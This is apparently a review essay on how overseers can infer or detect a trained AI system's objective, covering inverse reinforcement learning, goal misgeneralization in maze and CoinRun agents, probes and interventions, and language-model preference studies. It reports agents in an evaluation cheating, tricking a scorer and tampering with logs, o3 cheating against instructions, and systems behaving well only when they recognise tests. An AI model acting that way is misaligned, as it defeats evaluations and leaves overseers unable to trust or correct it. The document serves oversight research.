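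Kenton and colleagues' test requires an overseer who can change the environment, give the system a chance to learn about the change, and watch what it does. A deceptive system could refuse to adapt. MacDermott and colleagues also object that the method depends on the modeller labelling certain variables as "mechanisms", so that a model of the same mouse contains an agent with those labels and none without them. Their own measure avoids this problem and gives degrees instead of a yes or no, but they acknowledge that a score from one set of situations may not hold in another.

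### Many habits

According to *shard theory*, an account of learned values developed by Quintin Pope and Alex Turner, a trained system need not have a single goal. Training produces many influences on behaviour, called shards, each active in certain contexts. One shard might draw a mouse towards cheese when cheese is near, and another towards the corner where cheese used to be. The mouse's behaviour depends on which shards are active and how strong they are.

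A detector would then have to map which influences act in which contexts, which is much more work than finding a goal stored in one place. The overseer would also have to work out what happens when several influences combine in a context that never came up in training. Partial detection would be more useful, though, because an overseer who had found most of the shards could predict most of the system's behaviour. Finding most of a search algorithm might still leave the overseer with no idea what it was searching for.

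### Five hard cases

The table applies each definition to five systems. The last system is a model with dozens of trained habits that all serve one purpose. Researchers have built something close to it by training a language model to exploit dozens of quirks in how reward models score answers.

| Definition | Thermostat | Chess engine | Maze-solving network | Language model with a goal in its prompt | Dozens of habits serving one end |
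|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criterion for selecting actions | Yes: the set temperature | Yes: the evaluation function | Probably information about the cheese, but nobody has located the mechanism | The prompted goal, if it is what the model uses to choose | One objective if the habits share a criterion, otherwise dozens |
| Objective of an explicit search | None | Yes: the score that guides the search | Only if training produced a search | Only if the model generates and compares plans | None, if the habits run without search |
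| Target state in a world model | None, since it has no world model | Won positions, if the engine represents them as targets | The mouse at the cheese, if the network represents that | The outcome described, if the model represents it as a target | None, unless the model represents the end |
| Goal that best predicts behaviour | Keeping the room at the set temperature | Winning | Reaching the cheese, or a place where cheese usually is | The prompted goal, if it predicts better than its rivals | The common end |
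| Adaptation to changed consequences | No, but yes for the thermostat together with its designers | Only if the change reaches its model of the game | Usually no after training, but yes for the training process | Often yes, if someone tells the model what changed | Yes if the habits change to keep serving the end |
| Context-dependent influences | One fixed rule | A poor fit, since one function scores every position | Several pulls, strongest in different places | Trained habits that the prompt activates | Dozens |

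Kenton and colleagues count a thermostat as an agent only when it is considered together with the process that created it. If someone replaced the heater with a cooler, an existing thermostat would keep switching the cooler on in the cold, but designers who knew about the change would have built a different thermostat. Kenton and colleagues reach the same conclusion about most systems trained by *reinforcement learning*, in which a program adjusts a network to earn more reward. If, after training, the command for "left" began to move the mouse right, the network would keep giving the old commands, but retraining would produce new ones.

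Language models complicate this conclusion because they can respond to new information without any change to their weights. If a user tells a capable model that a tool now deletes files instead of copying them, the model will usually stop using it for copying. By Kenton and colleagues' standard, such a model can be an agent after training, even if a maze-solving network generally cannot.

Two definitions can each give a sensible objective for the chess engine and still disagree. An overseer can predict most of the engine's moves by assuming it is trying to win. But if its evaluation function overvalues queens, the engine will sometimes keep a queen and lose the game, and only an overseer who had looked at the function would predict this.

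The model with dozens of habits is the most awkward case for an overseer, because it has one objective, none or dozens, depending on the definition. When circumstances change, the model will keep following habits that no longer serve their common end if each is a separate rule, but will find new ways to serve that end if the habits share a criterion. An overseer could test which is true by telling the model about an opportunity that none of the habits covers and seeing whether the model takes it.

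The working definition is vague in this case, because nobody has said how much a set of rules must have in common to count as a single criterion. It still seems the best starting point, because it covers both simple rules and searches and refers to something that exists in the system before the outcome does. Predictive definitions are a useful supplement, because we can use them to notice when many harmless-looking habits add up to something harmful.

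### Objectives that form at run time

An overseer has time to study an objective that was fixed in training, because the weights that produce it stay the same. The overseer can stop the network, run it on thousands of chosen inputs and compare the activations. Colognese and Jose, for instance, recorded a maze-solving network 1,500 times to train their probes.

An objective that forms while a system is working may exist only in that run's activations and in the text the system has written so far. The weights contain a general ability to pursue goals, which may be much the same whatever the goal is. Inspecting them could reveal this ability without revealing what the system will use it for. To train a probe, the overseer also needs examples labelled with the objective. The overseer can't label them until someone has thought of that objective, and the run may end before there are enough examples.

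This is compatible with Colognese and Jose's expectation that run-time information about a target is *easier* to detect than information that doesn't change. They mean facts such as where the cheese is in the current maze. The cheese moves from maze to maze, so a researcher can check whether some activations change with its location. What cheese looks like stays the same, so a researcher can't use this check to find that information. In both cases the network's objective is still to reach cheese, whereas a system that forms a new objective at run time starts using its information for something else.

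A goal stated in a prompt is an exception because the overseer can read it, but the model may form other objectives while working toward it.

### What the agents in the Hugging Face incident were after

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face during an evaluation of hacking skills called ExploitGym. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes METR's six-day investigation at OpenAI. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, the investigators concluded that the agents wanted to understand how ExploitGym's scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers, which was an obvious guess.

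The order of events supports their reading. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary of the report, writes that the agents developed a universal cheat for ExploitGym within four hours, then spent days trying to trick the scorer into accepting cheats, and even tried to tamper with logs. Agents that merely lacked the answers would have had little reason to spend days on the scorer.

Still, the agents probably had a further reason for wanting to understand the scorer. Plausibly, they wanted it to accept their cheats so that they would get high scores. On the predictive definition, any of these three aims could count as a goal, since each predicts much of what the agents did. Kenton and colleagues' test would distinguish them. An experimenter could rerun the evaluation with agents who know that the scorer's details make no difference to their scores. If they lost interest in the scorer, understanding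 it was an instrumental subgoal.

This distinction affects what an overseer should look for before an evaluation. Developers probably never trained the agents to investigate this scorer. A detector that examined the model beforehand might at best have found something more general, such as a tendency to seek high scores by any available means. The overseer would still have had to predict that this tendency would lead the agents to spend days working on a scorer.

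The evidence for the motive is also weakened by spoofing, which noze reports in 7% of the transcripts the investigators examined. Most of the record is intact, but an investigator who infers motives from what agents wrote must first establish that the agents wrote it. And a single motive for hundreds of agents is a summary that may not fit some of them.

### Do language models have coherent goals?

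If a language model had one stable objective, its choices ought to be consistent with one another. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Utility Engineering*. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible states of the world, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property". They showed pairs of these descriptions, in both orders, to 23 language models and had each model choose the state it preferred.

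To these choices they fitted a model in which the utility of each outcome varies randomly around an average. The probability of choosing x over y is then

P(x ≻ y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

where μ is an outcome's average utility, σ² is how much its utility varies, and Φ converts the result into a probability between 0 and 1. If two outcomes have the same average utility, the model predicts an even split.

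The larger the language model, the better this formula predicted choices that Mazeika and colleagues had held back. They also looked for cycles, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z, and z to x. The largest models had cycles in fewer than 1% of triples, compared with a quarter if the choices were made by coin flip. Probes could recover the utilities from the models' activations, more accurately in larger models. On open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models gave their highest-utility answer more than 60% of the time.

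Some of the preferences were disturbing. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, valued one Japanese life about as much as ten American lives. Mazeika and colleagues note that the model may deny this preference if asked directly. They conclude that value systems have emerged in language models in a meaningful sense.

Later work challenges both the coherence of these preferences and their importance. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, asked seven open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, to compare every pair among 50 items. They did this for four kinds of item: jokes, people in moral dilemmas, city populations and the half-lives of isotopes. They checked a condition that must hold if a model has a single ranking plus random noise of the same kind for every item. If A beats B and B beats C at least half the time, then

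P(A beats C) ≥ the larger of P(A beats B) and P(B beats C)

The models broke this condition much more often than noise could explain, even when Chawla and colleagues kept the prompt and the order of the options fixed. When GPT-OSS 20B had to choose whom a runaway car should kill, it chose a male athlete over a male executive, the executive over an old woman, and the old woman over the athlete.

Chawla and colleagues explain such cycles as a mixture of several consistent rankings. Suppose a model uses each of three rankings a third of the time: A > B > C, B > C > A, and C > A > B. Each ranking is perfectly consistent, but overall A beats B two times in three, B beats C two times in three, and C beats A two times in three. To measure how many rankings a model effectively uses, they compute

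k = exp(−Σ wᵢ ln wᵢ)

where wᵢ is the share of choices that come from ranking i. Two equally common rankings give k = 2. On the moral dilemmas, k ranged from 1.00 for Gemma 4 31B to 4.89 for DeepSeek-R1 14B. But Gemma 4 31B had a k of 3.12 on jokes, so a model can be consistent in one domain and not in another.

This is a serious problem for inferring a single utility function for a model, because the average ranking may differ from whatever produces a given answer. But it would be premature to call each ranking a separate set of values, because some of the largest numbers come from questions of fact.

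OLMo 3 7B had a k of 4.86 when comparing city populations, where the different rankings more likely reflect patchy knowledge or different rules of thumb. Chawla and colleagues claim only that the models behave as if they had several rankings.

The two sets of results are less contradictory than they look. Chawla and colleagues used models with 7 to 35 billion parameters, while Mazeika and colleagues found the fewest cycles in their largest models. The formula that Mazeika and colleagues fitted also allows some outcomes to be noisier than others, so it can violate Chawla and colleagues' condition without any mixture of rankings. But it can't produce a true majority cycle like the one with the athlete. A single ranking can also predict most choices correctly while getting the rest systematically wrong.

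*LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (Ford, Bahk and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar problem when language models judge what another person would want. If a model estimates how much someone would pay for each of two items, the difference should match its estimate of what that person would pay to exchange them. The models' estimates were not consistent in this way, and the paper concludes that no single utility function can faithfully summarise them. Because these judgments are about someone else's preferences, they are only indirect evidence about the model's own objectives.

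Even a perfectly coherent ranking might have no effect on what a model does. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) repeated the preference measurements on seven models and found them highly coherent, with a single ranking predicting 94.4% of held-back choices on average. They then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition. The prompt said that if the model's entry won, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome, which the model had ranked high in some cases and low in others. Other language models judged the entries without knowing which kind of outcome the model had been offered.

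The entries written for a preferred outcome won 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance (95% confidence interval 48.7% to 53.6%). None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable improvement. The models could do better, since urging them to make an effort improved the work in 25 of the 28 combinations, with an average win rate of 76.8%. The promised outcomes did have some effect. When winning would fund something harmful, the models' entries won only 40.5% of the time against entries with no sponsor.

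This is strong evidence against treating a ranking from a questionnaire as a list of objectives, but weaker evidence that the preferences have no effect. The models may not have believed that a sponsor would fund anything, and the confidence interval does not rule out a small effect. Zhou and Ackerman also cite a study by Slama and colleagues in which models' preferences matched the donations they recommended and the requests they refused, while the effects on task performance were mixed or absent. A model's preferences may therefore influence its advice without making it work harder.

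## Why behaviour does not settle the objective

The language models that Zhou and Ackerman tested ranked outcomes consistently, but the rankings did not predict how well the models worked. An objective inferred from behaviour may also fail to predict what a system will do, because several objectives can fit all the behaviour an overseer has seen and still lead to different actions in a new situation. Better tests can rule out many of these objectives, but not all.

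### Inferring a reward from behaviour

*Inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL) infers a reward function that would explain observed behaviour, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning produces a policy from a given reward function. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* gives the example of driving. Nobody can easily write down how much more pedestrians matter than stop signs, but a program could estimate this from recordings of human drivers. An overseer might hope to use the same method to infer a trained network's objective.

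Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell described the problem in 2000 and recognised that many reward functions usually fit the same behaviour. The simplest is a reward that never varies. Suppose an agent gets a reward of 1 at every step, whatever it does, and values each reward at 0.9 times as much for every step it has to wait. (This number is the discount factor, γ.) Then every policy is worth

1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10

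so every policy is optimal, and a constant reward fits any behaviour at all.

Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate Ng and Russell's general condition. A policy π is optimal for a reward R exactly when, for every action a,

(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0

P_π and P_a contain the probabilities of moving between states under the policy and under action a. I is the identity matrix, and (I − γP_π)⁻¹R is the agent's expected total discounted reward from each state. The condition therefore means that the agent never gains by taking action a for one step instead of following its policy. A reward of zero everywhere always satisfies the condition, because it gives 0 ≥ 0.

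Many rewards usually make the observed behaviour optimal, so an IRL program needs another rule for choosing among them. Ng and Russell preferred rewards that make the observed action much better than the next best one, and rewards that are zero in most states. These rules exclude the constant reward, but they are only assumptions about what makes a good explanation.

Some of the other rewards that fit look nothing like the original. In 1999, Ng, Daishi Harada and Russell showed in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* that adding

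γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to a reward leaves the optimal policy unchanged. Here s is the agent's current state, s′ is the next one, and Φ is any function that gives each state a number, called its potential. Suppose an agent can go from a start straight to an exit, or through a hall. If γ is 0.9 and the potentials are 2 for the start, 20 for the hall and 0 for the exit, the rewards change as follows:

| Move | Original reward | New reward |
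|---|---|---|
| Start to exit | 5 | 5 + 0 − 2 = 3 |
| Start to hall | 0 | 0 + 18 − 2 = 16 |
| Stay in hall | 0 | 0 + 18 − 20 = −2 |
| Hall to exit | 10 | 10 + 0 − 20 = −10 |

With the original rewards, the route through the hall is worth 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9, compared with 5 for the direct route. With the new ones, it is worth 16 + 0.9 × (−10) = 7, compared with 3. The agent prefers the hall route by 4 in both cases. It also doesn't stay in the hall under the new rewards, since staying forever is worth −20 and leaving is worth −10. The potential that the agent gains by entering a state cancels the potential it loses by leaving, so every route from the start changes in value by the same amount.

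An overseer who took the new rewards at face value would conclude that the agent likes the hall and dislikes the exit. This would not lead to wrong predictions, because the two rewards produce the same behaviour. But it would be a mistake to evaluate an objective by reading its rewards as likes and dislikes without working out the policy they produce.

### The cheese and the corner

The more dangerous ambiguity is between rewards that favour the same behaviour in every situation so far but different behaviour in the next. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) deliberately created this ambiguity in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Following a suggestion by Hubinger, they trained a network to guide a mouse through randomly generated mazes with the cheese always in the upper right corner. "Go to the cheese" and "go to the corner" explained the mouse's behaviour in these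 mazes equally well. When they then put the cheese in random places, the mouse ignored it and went to the corner, still navigating competently.

Langosco and colleagues use the term *goal misgeneralization* for cases where a system keeps its abilities in a new environment but pursues the wrong goal. To distinguish this from plain incompetence, they compared two explanations of an agent's path in a small grid. One assumed that the agent was trying to reach some square, and the other that it was following a fixed routine. They scored each explanation by the negative log-probability of the path, where lower is better. For an agent that went to the goal's old location, the goal explanation fit better, scoring 14.1 against 30 for the routine. For an agent that got stuck when it started somewhere new, the routine fit slightly better, scoring 69 against 72 for the goal. Behaviour can therefore provide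 good evidence that a system has *some* goal, at least in a world small enough to list the possible goals. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that the calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger worlds.

Moving the cheese rules out "go to the cheese" for that network, but it doesn't always produce such a clear answer. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023) examined a network trained with the cheese anywhere in a 5 × 5 region at the top right. In some new mazes the mouse went to the corner, and in others it went to the cheese. Neither goal alone fits this behaviour, which looks more like the competing influences of shard theory. (Researchers have also trained probes on maze networks of this kind.)

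Langosco and colleagues found similar ambiguities in other games. They trained one agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then offered it a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials, so it had learned to follow the colour more than the shape. Another agent earned rewards for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so it made sense to collect every key. When they reversed the proportions, the agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys, although half of them were useless. It had learned to collect keys as an end in itself, not just as a means of opening chests.

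In the game CoinRun, an agent runs past obstacles to a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. When Langosco and colleagues moved the coin, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end. This behaviour was still consistent with two objectives, "move right" and "move to the wall", so they built levels with a wall that the agent could pass through. The agent reached the wall 114 times and ran on through it every time, which supports "move right".

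The network also had a critic, which estimated future reward and helped train the part that chose the actions. The critic gave its highest values to positions just in front of the wall. So the two parts had learned different stand-ins for the coin. On the working definition, "move right" is the better candidate for the objective, because the critic did not choose the actions. An overseer who examined only the critic would have made a wrong prediction.

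Varied training makes these errors less likely. Goal misgeneralization in CoinRun fell sharply when just 2% of the training levels had randomly placed coins. In a replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level learned to find them anywhere. The maze agent needed more variation, and kept relying on location until the region where the cheese could appear was quite large. Coin position is an obvious feature to vary, but developers can't vary features they haven't thought of.

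### Choosing the tests

The permeable wall worked because the experimenters designed it to distinguish between two particular hypotheses. Amin and Singh asked how much an experimenter could learn by choosing environments in this way. In one of their examples, an agent always takes the shortest path to a square x. It might care only about x, or it might also value another square, y, and pass through it whenever that adds no steps. An experimenter can find out which by rearranging the walls. In one arrangement, the agent goes to y when x is at least 11 steps away and y is at most four, which also indicates how much it values each.

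If the experimenter can create any environment, they can find the whole reward function with few tests. To find the best state, the experimenter pairs up the states and lets the agent choose whether to stay or switch within each pair. A single environment can test all the pairs at once, so each environment halves the number of candidates. The experimenter finds the worst state in the same way. In each remaining state, the agent then chooses between staying there and taking a gamble that leads to the worst state with probability α and otherwise to the best. The value of α at which the agent is indifferent shows where that state's reward lies between the two extremes. For 100 states and an accuracy of 0.01, this takes about 21 environments: seven to find the best state, seven to find the worst and seven to narrow down α.

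The method can't recover the scale of the rewards or a constant added to all of them, but neither affects behaviour. It also can't rule out that the agent has a constant reward and happened to act this way. Amin and Singh avoid the potentials in the start-and-hall example by attaching rewards only to states, not to moves between them.

Experimenters can't create every environment they want, and they may learn little from just one. In a simulation on a 10 × 10 grid, Amin and Singh gave one square a reward of 10, five squares a reward of 1, and the rest 0. Even the best of many attempts to infer these rewards from behaviour in a single maze was wrong by more than 5 on at least one square.

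The objectives of agents that sometimes make mistakes can be easier to infer than those of perfect agents, because the frequency of a mistake indicates how much reward it loses. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) considers agents that favour better actions but choose partly at random. If an observer knows their policies in two sufficiently different environments, or with two different discount factors, the observer can determine the reward up to a constant. However, this result assumes that the observer knows exactly how the randomness works.

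Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) explain in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* when the remaining ambiguity matters. If someone only wants a policy that works in the environment where the data came from, any reward with the same optimal policies is sufficient. An overseer usually wants to predict behaviour in other environments, which requires knowing much more about the reward.

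Suppose pressing a button leads to a red room or a green room with equal probability. One possible reward function gives 1 for either room, and another gives 101 for the red room and −99 for the green one. Both average 1, so an agent would press the button equally readily under either. If the deployed version of the button always leads to the green room, pressing it is worth 1 under the first reward function and −99 under the second. Skalse and colleagues prove that data from one environment can leave the reward function almost unconstrained wherever another environment works differently. This worst-case result depends on letting rewards vary with where an action leads.

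### Agents that make mistakes

All these methods assume that the observer knows how well the agent pursues its reward. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop this assumption. They describe an agent as a pair (p, R), where R is its reward function and p is its *planner*, the rule that turns a reward into a policy, including any biases and errors. The observer sees only the resulting policy,

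π = p(R)

and many pairs give the same result. In fact, any reward is compatible with any policy, because the planner might ignore the reward completely.

A chess player who tries to win and plans well makes the same moves as one who wants to lose but always picks the worst move for that purpose. In general, reversing both the planner and the reward cancels out:

(−p)(−R) = p(R)

Watching the player in more games doesn't help, since the two agree in every position. MacDermott and colleagues' measure has the same ambiguity when β can be negative.

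Choosing the simplest explanation of the behaviour does not settle the objective. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a pair (p, R), a planner and a reward, by the length of the shortest program that produces it. A program for (p, R) needs only a small addition to produce (−p, −R), so the two pairs are almost equally simple. Some absurd pairs are also close to the simplest possible. In one, the planner always produces the observed policy and the reward is zero. In another, the reward is 1 for doing whatever the policy does and 0 for anything else, and the planner takes the action with the highest immediate reward.

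The correct pair for a human is probably more complicated than these because it has to record every bias in detail. For example, a realistic planner would have to include the fact that irrelevant numbers influence how much people will pay for chocolate more than how much they will pay for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann offer this part of the argument as a conjecture. They also admit that program length depends on the programming language, and that one could invent a language in which the correct pair is the shortest.

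Simplicity still fails to rule out the absurd planner-reward pairs if it also counts how long the program takes to run, because those pairs can run almost as fast as the policy itself. Penalising only the planner's complexity or only the reward's fails because each absurd pair has either a trivial planner or a trivial reward. Requiring the two to be about equally complex fails because combining the pairs can spread the complexity evenly.

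They reply that observers need *normative assumptions*, beliefs about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational. People often agree about what others want and where they go wrong, so they must share some such assumptions. Researchers have tried to build these into their methods. Some assume particular biases, such as short-sighted planning, and infer the bias and the preferences together. Another approach starts with a nearly rational planner and adjusts it to fit the observed behaviour.

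Training rewards success, so it is unlikely to produce an AI system that is very good at frustrating its own aims, but it could still produce one that is bad at achieving them. For example, a coding agent that rarely tampers with its tests might have no inclination to cheat, or it might be inclined to cheat but seldom notice an opportunity. The difference has little effect on what this agent does, but it would greatly affect what a more capable agent with the same objective would do.

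Another reply is to use evidence other than behaviour. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice is playing poker with Bob and has a hand that only four tens could beat. Bob has been playing confidently, and Alice calls his bet. She might want his money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she might want to flatter him by letting him win, and have guessed from his manner that he has the tens. The two rewards are exact opposites, yet they lead to the same action.

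Armstrong and Mindermann write both versions of Alice as short programs. One estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above 0.5. The other estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below 0.5. Anyone who could read the program would know which Alice it described, provided that the variable labelled "cards" really represented the cards. An observer might also learn a lot by watching her play when she knows Bob's cards.

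### Inferring a language model's goal

Recent methods produce rewards that are easier to read. In *GRACE*, Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues (2025) use language models to write reward functions as computer code, and an evolutionary search to find code that fits recordings of expert behaviour. They report highly accurate rewards on three benchmarks, including AndroidWorld, which tests agents on phone tasks. A person can check this code more easily than a reward stored in a neural network, but readable code can still express the wrong goal. If every recorded level had its coin at the end, code that rewarded running to the right would fit the recordings as well as code that rewarded reaching the coin.

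*Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* (2025) recommends IRL for analysing the rewards that developers use to train language models on human feedback. That would help with outer alignment, because an overseer could see what training rewarded. The trained model's objective might still differ from what training rewarded, as the mouse's did.

Zhou and Ackerman tried more directly to infer what a model wants from its outputs, using preference rankings. The rankings predicted nearly all the held-back choices, but those choices came from the same kind of question used to fit the rankings. This is like testing the CoinRun agent on new levels with the coin still at the end, where "get the coin" would predict its behaviour almost perfectly. The writing competition was more like moving the coin, and the rankings were of no measurable use there.

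METR also changed the situation by asking o3 not to cheat, but o3's response doesn't show what objective it put ahead of the instructions. The model might have been after a high score, or it might have learned a habit of exploiting scorers whether or not this raised its score. As with the agents in the Hugging Face incident, one could test this by arranging the task so that cheating doesn't affect the score. Auditing agents, which test models through conversation, could try many such variations, but they too would have to think of the right alternatives.

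### When the system recognises the test

Amin and Singh assume that the agent acts optimally for its reward in every test. This is reasonable for a maze-solving mouse that doesn't know anyone is watching. Like the agent in Hubinger and colleagues' 3 × 3 grid, a more capable system may know that its developers will retrain it if they dislike the result. Behaving well may then be the best policy whether its objective is good or bad.

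The value of further tests then depends on how the system recognises them. Suppose an overseer thinks there is a 10% chance that a system has a bad objective. If it does, it will misbehave in a test unless it recognises the test, which happens 90% of the time. A good system always passes. After one pass, the probability of a bad objective is

(0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9) ≈ 9.1%

so the overseer has learned very little. If the system has an independent chance of recognising each test, 20 passes reduce the probability to about 1.3%. But tests from the same developer often have something in common, such as unusually tidy files or invented company names. If a bad system has a 90% chance of knowing this sign and can then recognise every test, the probability after 20 passes is still 9.1%.

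An overseer can make tests more realistic or watch the system doing real work. Both help with ordinary misbehaviour, such as cheating on a coding task, where giving the system a real opportunity to misbehave risks only limited damage. But the overseer can't safely give the system a real opportunity to cause irreversible harm, so it has to simulate one, and the system may recognise the simulation.

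## Reading an objective from a network's internals

A system that recognises a test can behave well until the test is over, but to plan anything it still needs information about its target. An overseer who could find that information inside the network wouldn't have to wait for the system to act on it. In *High-level interpretability*, Colognese and Jose expect an objective to have two properties that would help an overseer find it:

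- It contains variables that carry information about the target.
- The system's action-selection mechanism uses those variables.

An AI system that is trying to remove its off-switch will probably have to keep track of where the switch is and how people guard it. An overseer could vary these facts in the system's inputs and look for parts of the network whose activity changes with them. If those parts also help determine the system's actions, they may be part of its objective.

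### Probing three maze-solving networks

Colognese and Jose tried this on networks that guide a mouse through mazes of up to 25 × 25 squares. They compared three networks with the same layout, two of which came from Langosco and colleagues' work on goal misgeneralization. The *cheese network* was trained on mazes with cheese anywhere in a 15 × 15 region, and it finds cheese fairly reliably wherever it is. The *top-right network* was trained only on mazes with cheese in the top right corner, so it goes to that corner and ignores cheese elsewhere. The third network was untrained and had random weights, so anything a probe found in it came from the network's layout rather than from learning.

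The researchers took about 1,500 pictures of mazes with objects in different places and recorded each network's activations at many layers. They then trained probes to predict an object's position from one layer's activations, and scored them on pictures held back from training. All the probes were linear, meaning they only multiply each activation by a weight and add up the results. One type used a whole layer to predict a coordinate, such as how far to the left the mouse was. The other took one spot in the maze at a time and predicted whether the object was there; its baseline score was 0.5.

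Colognese and Jose predicted beforehand that the cheese's position would be easier to recover from the later layers of the cheese network than from those of the other two networks, because only the cheese network needs it to choose a path. They also expected that in a maze with both cheese and a red gem, the cheese network's middle and later layers would track the cheese and the mouse but not the gem.

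Both predictions held. In the middle and later layers, the probes recovered the cheese's position best from the cheese network. The spot-by-spot probes scored higher in the early and middle layers than in the later ones, which fits the layers' apparent roles. Early layers pick out rough paths, middle layers mark where objects are, and later layers seem to hold more abstract information such as "go left". Even probes on the random network scored above 0.5, because its layers pass on a transformed version of the picture.

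Two comparisons suggest that the cheese network doesn't use the gem's position, and that the low gem scores in its later layers don't just reflect gems being hard to detect. The probes had more trouble finding the gem than the cheese in the original picture, but the mouse was even harder to find there, and the probes found it easily in the later layers. The probes also found the gem about as well in the cheese network as in the random network. Colognese and Jose present the experiments as initial exploration, not rigorous analysis.

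### A simple detector and its limits

Colognese and Jose adapted the second experiment to demonstrate objective detection. An overseer wants the mouse to go to the cheese but worries that it is pursuing the gem. The overseer lets the mouse take one step, records the picture and the activations, and resets the maze. After doing this 1,500 times, the overseer trains probes for both objects. If the gem scores higher than the cheese in the layers that probably determine the actions, the overseer shuts the network down. In the demonstration, the cheese scored higher, so the overseer could let the mouse run. The method also worked to some extent when a yellow star replaced the gem.

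This detector can't distinguish "reach the cheese" from "avoid the cheese", because a mouse needs to know where the cheese is in either case. Similarly, a system that protects its off-switch may track the switch as closely as one that aims to remove it. In a maze, the overseer can find out which objective the mouse has by watching it for a few steps. Project Telos, a later research programme, combines behavioural tests with probes for the state of the environment and the distance to the goal. But an overseer worried about an off-switch wants to know the system's objective before it acts.

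The detector also can't identify the objective "go to the top right". When Colognese and Jose probed for the corner's position, they found that all the models tracked it, so a high score didn't show where a mouse was heading. If an overseer used the detector on the top-right network, either the cheese or the gem would almost certainly score higher, and the overseer would get a confident but wrong answer, because the network pursues neither.

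To avoid this mistake, the overseer would have to list the right objective among the candidates and have a working probe for it. That is easy when the only candidates are cheese and a gem. Colognese and Jose expect that choosing what to track will be very difficult for a capable system acting in the real world. There are too many possibilities to test them all, and the system's concepts may not match human ones.

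The experiments mainly test the first property, that the network contains information about the target. They hardly test the second because Colognese and Jose could only guess where the network selects its actions.

### What a probe measures

Colognese and Jose originally treated a probe's score as a stand-in for *mutual information*, which is how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. A reader named Nora objected that a network's activations never hold more information about something than its input does. Colognese and Jose accepted the objection and added it to the post.

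The objection follows from a result called the data-processing inequality. Let X be the cheese's position, S the picture of the maze, and A the activations in some layer. The network computes A from S alone, so

I(X; A) ≤ I(X; S)

where I is mutual information. If the cheese is equally likely to be in any of 100 squares, a clear picture contains log₂ 100 ≈ 6.6 bits of information about its position, and no layer can contain more. Training can't add to this. A random network may even preserve all 6.6 bits in a scrambled form, in which case it has as much information about the cheese as the cheese network, or more.

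A probe measures *usable* information, which is the information that a probe of its type can extract. Suppose a network receives two signals, each of which is on or off at random, and a researcher wants to know whether exactly one is on. The two signals determine the answer, so they contain one bit of information about it. But a linear probe that reads the signals directly can be right in at most three of the four cases. If a later unit computes whether exactly one signal is on, a linear probe on that unit is always right. The unit contains the same one bit of information, but in a form that the probe can use.

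The objection changes how to interpret the maze experiments' scores, but the cheese network still scored highest. This suggests that training put the cheese's position in a form that is easy to read out, which is more likely to happen with information the network uses. But the scores also depend on the probe. It was important to run the same probes on a random network, which had learned nothing, because a more powerful probe could unscramble the picture by itself and would score well there too.

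### From presence to use

Information that is easy to read from a network's activations may still have no effect on what the network does. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) gives an example from a puzzle game in which a player pushes boxes around a grid until every box is on a target. Most of the study's probes made accurate predictions from the network's activations, but changing the activations they read usually had little effect on the network's actions. The main exception was a probe that predicted which direction each box would move.

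In a *causal intervention*, a researcher keeps the input fixed, changes some activations while the network is running, and checks whether its behaviour changes as predicted. If it does, the network uses those activations. A probe can't show this by itself because it only reads them.

Ulisse Mini, Turner and colleagues used interventions to study a maze network in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*. A layer about halfway through the network has 32,768 activations, divided into 128 *channels*. Each channel is a 16 × 16 grid laid out like a map of the maze. By looking at the channels, Mini and colleagues found 11 in which high activations tracked the cheese's position.

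Mini and colleagues tested these channels by running the network on one maze while replacing the channels' activations with those from another. If the channels matter only because they track the cheese, the replacement should affect the mouse's moves only when the cheese is somewhere else in the second maze. In each of 200 mazes, they checked the mouse's most likely move at the square where the routes to the cheese and to the corner split. The replacement changed that move in 40% of cases when the cheese was elsewhere in the second maze and in 11% when it was in the same place, so the channels also carry information besides the cheese's position.

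In another test, they set a single activation in one of these channels to a high value. The mouse often ignored the real cheese and went to the part of the maze matching that activation's position. This worked less well for places far from the route to the top right corner. They measured overall success by the geometric mean of the probabilities of each move on the direct route to a chosen square. Averaged over all the squares in 13 × 13 mazes, this mean was 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. Moving the cheese itself worked better still, so the network must have other ways of tracking cheese that they did not find.

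The edit probably didn't change the network's objective, although Mini and colleagues describe it as retargeting the network. The mouse went to the edited spot because the rest of the network treated that spot as if it contained cheese. Hiding the cheese and putting a convincing fake elsewhere would also control where the mouse goes without changing its objective.

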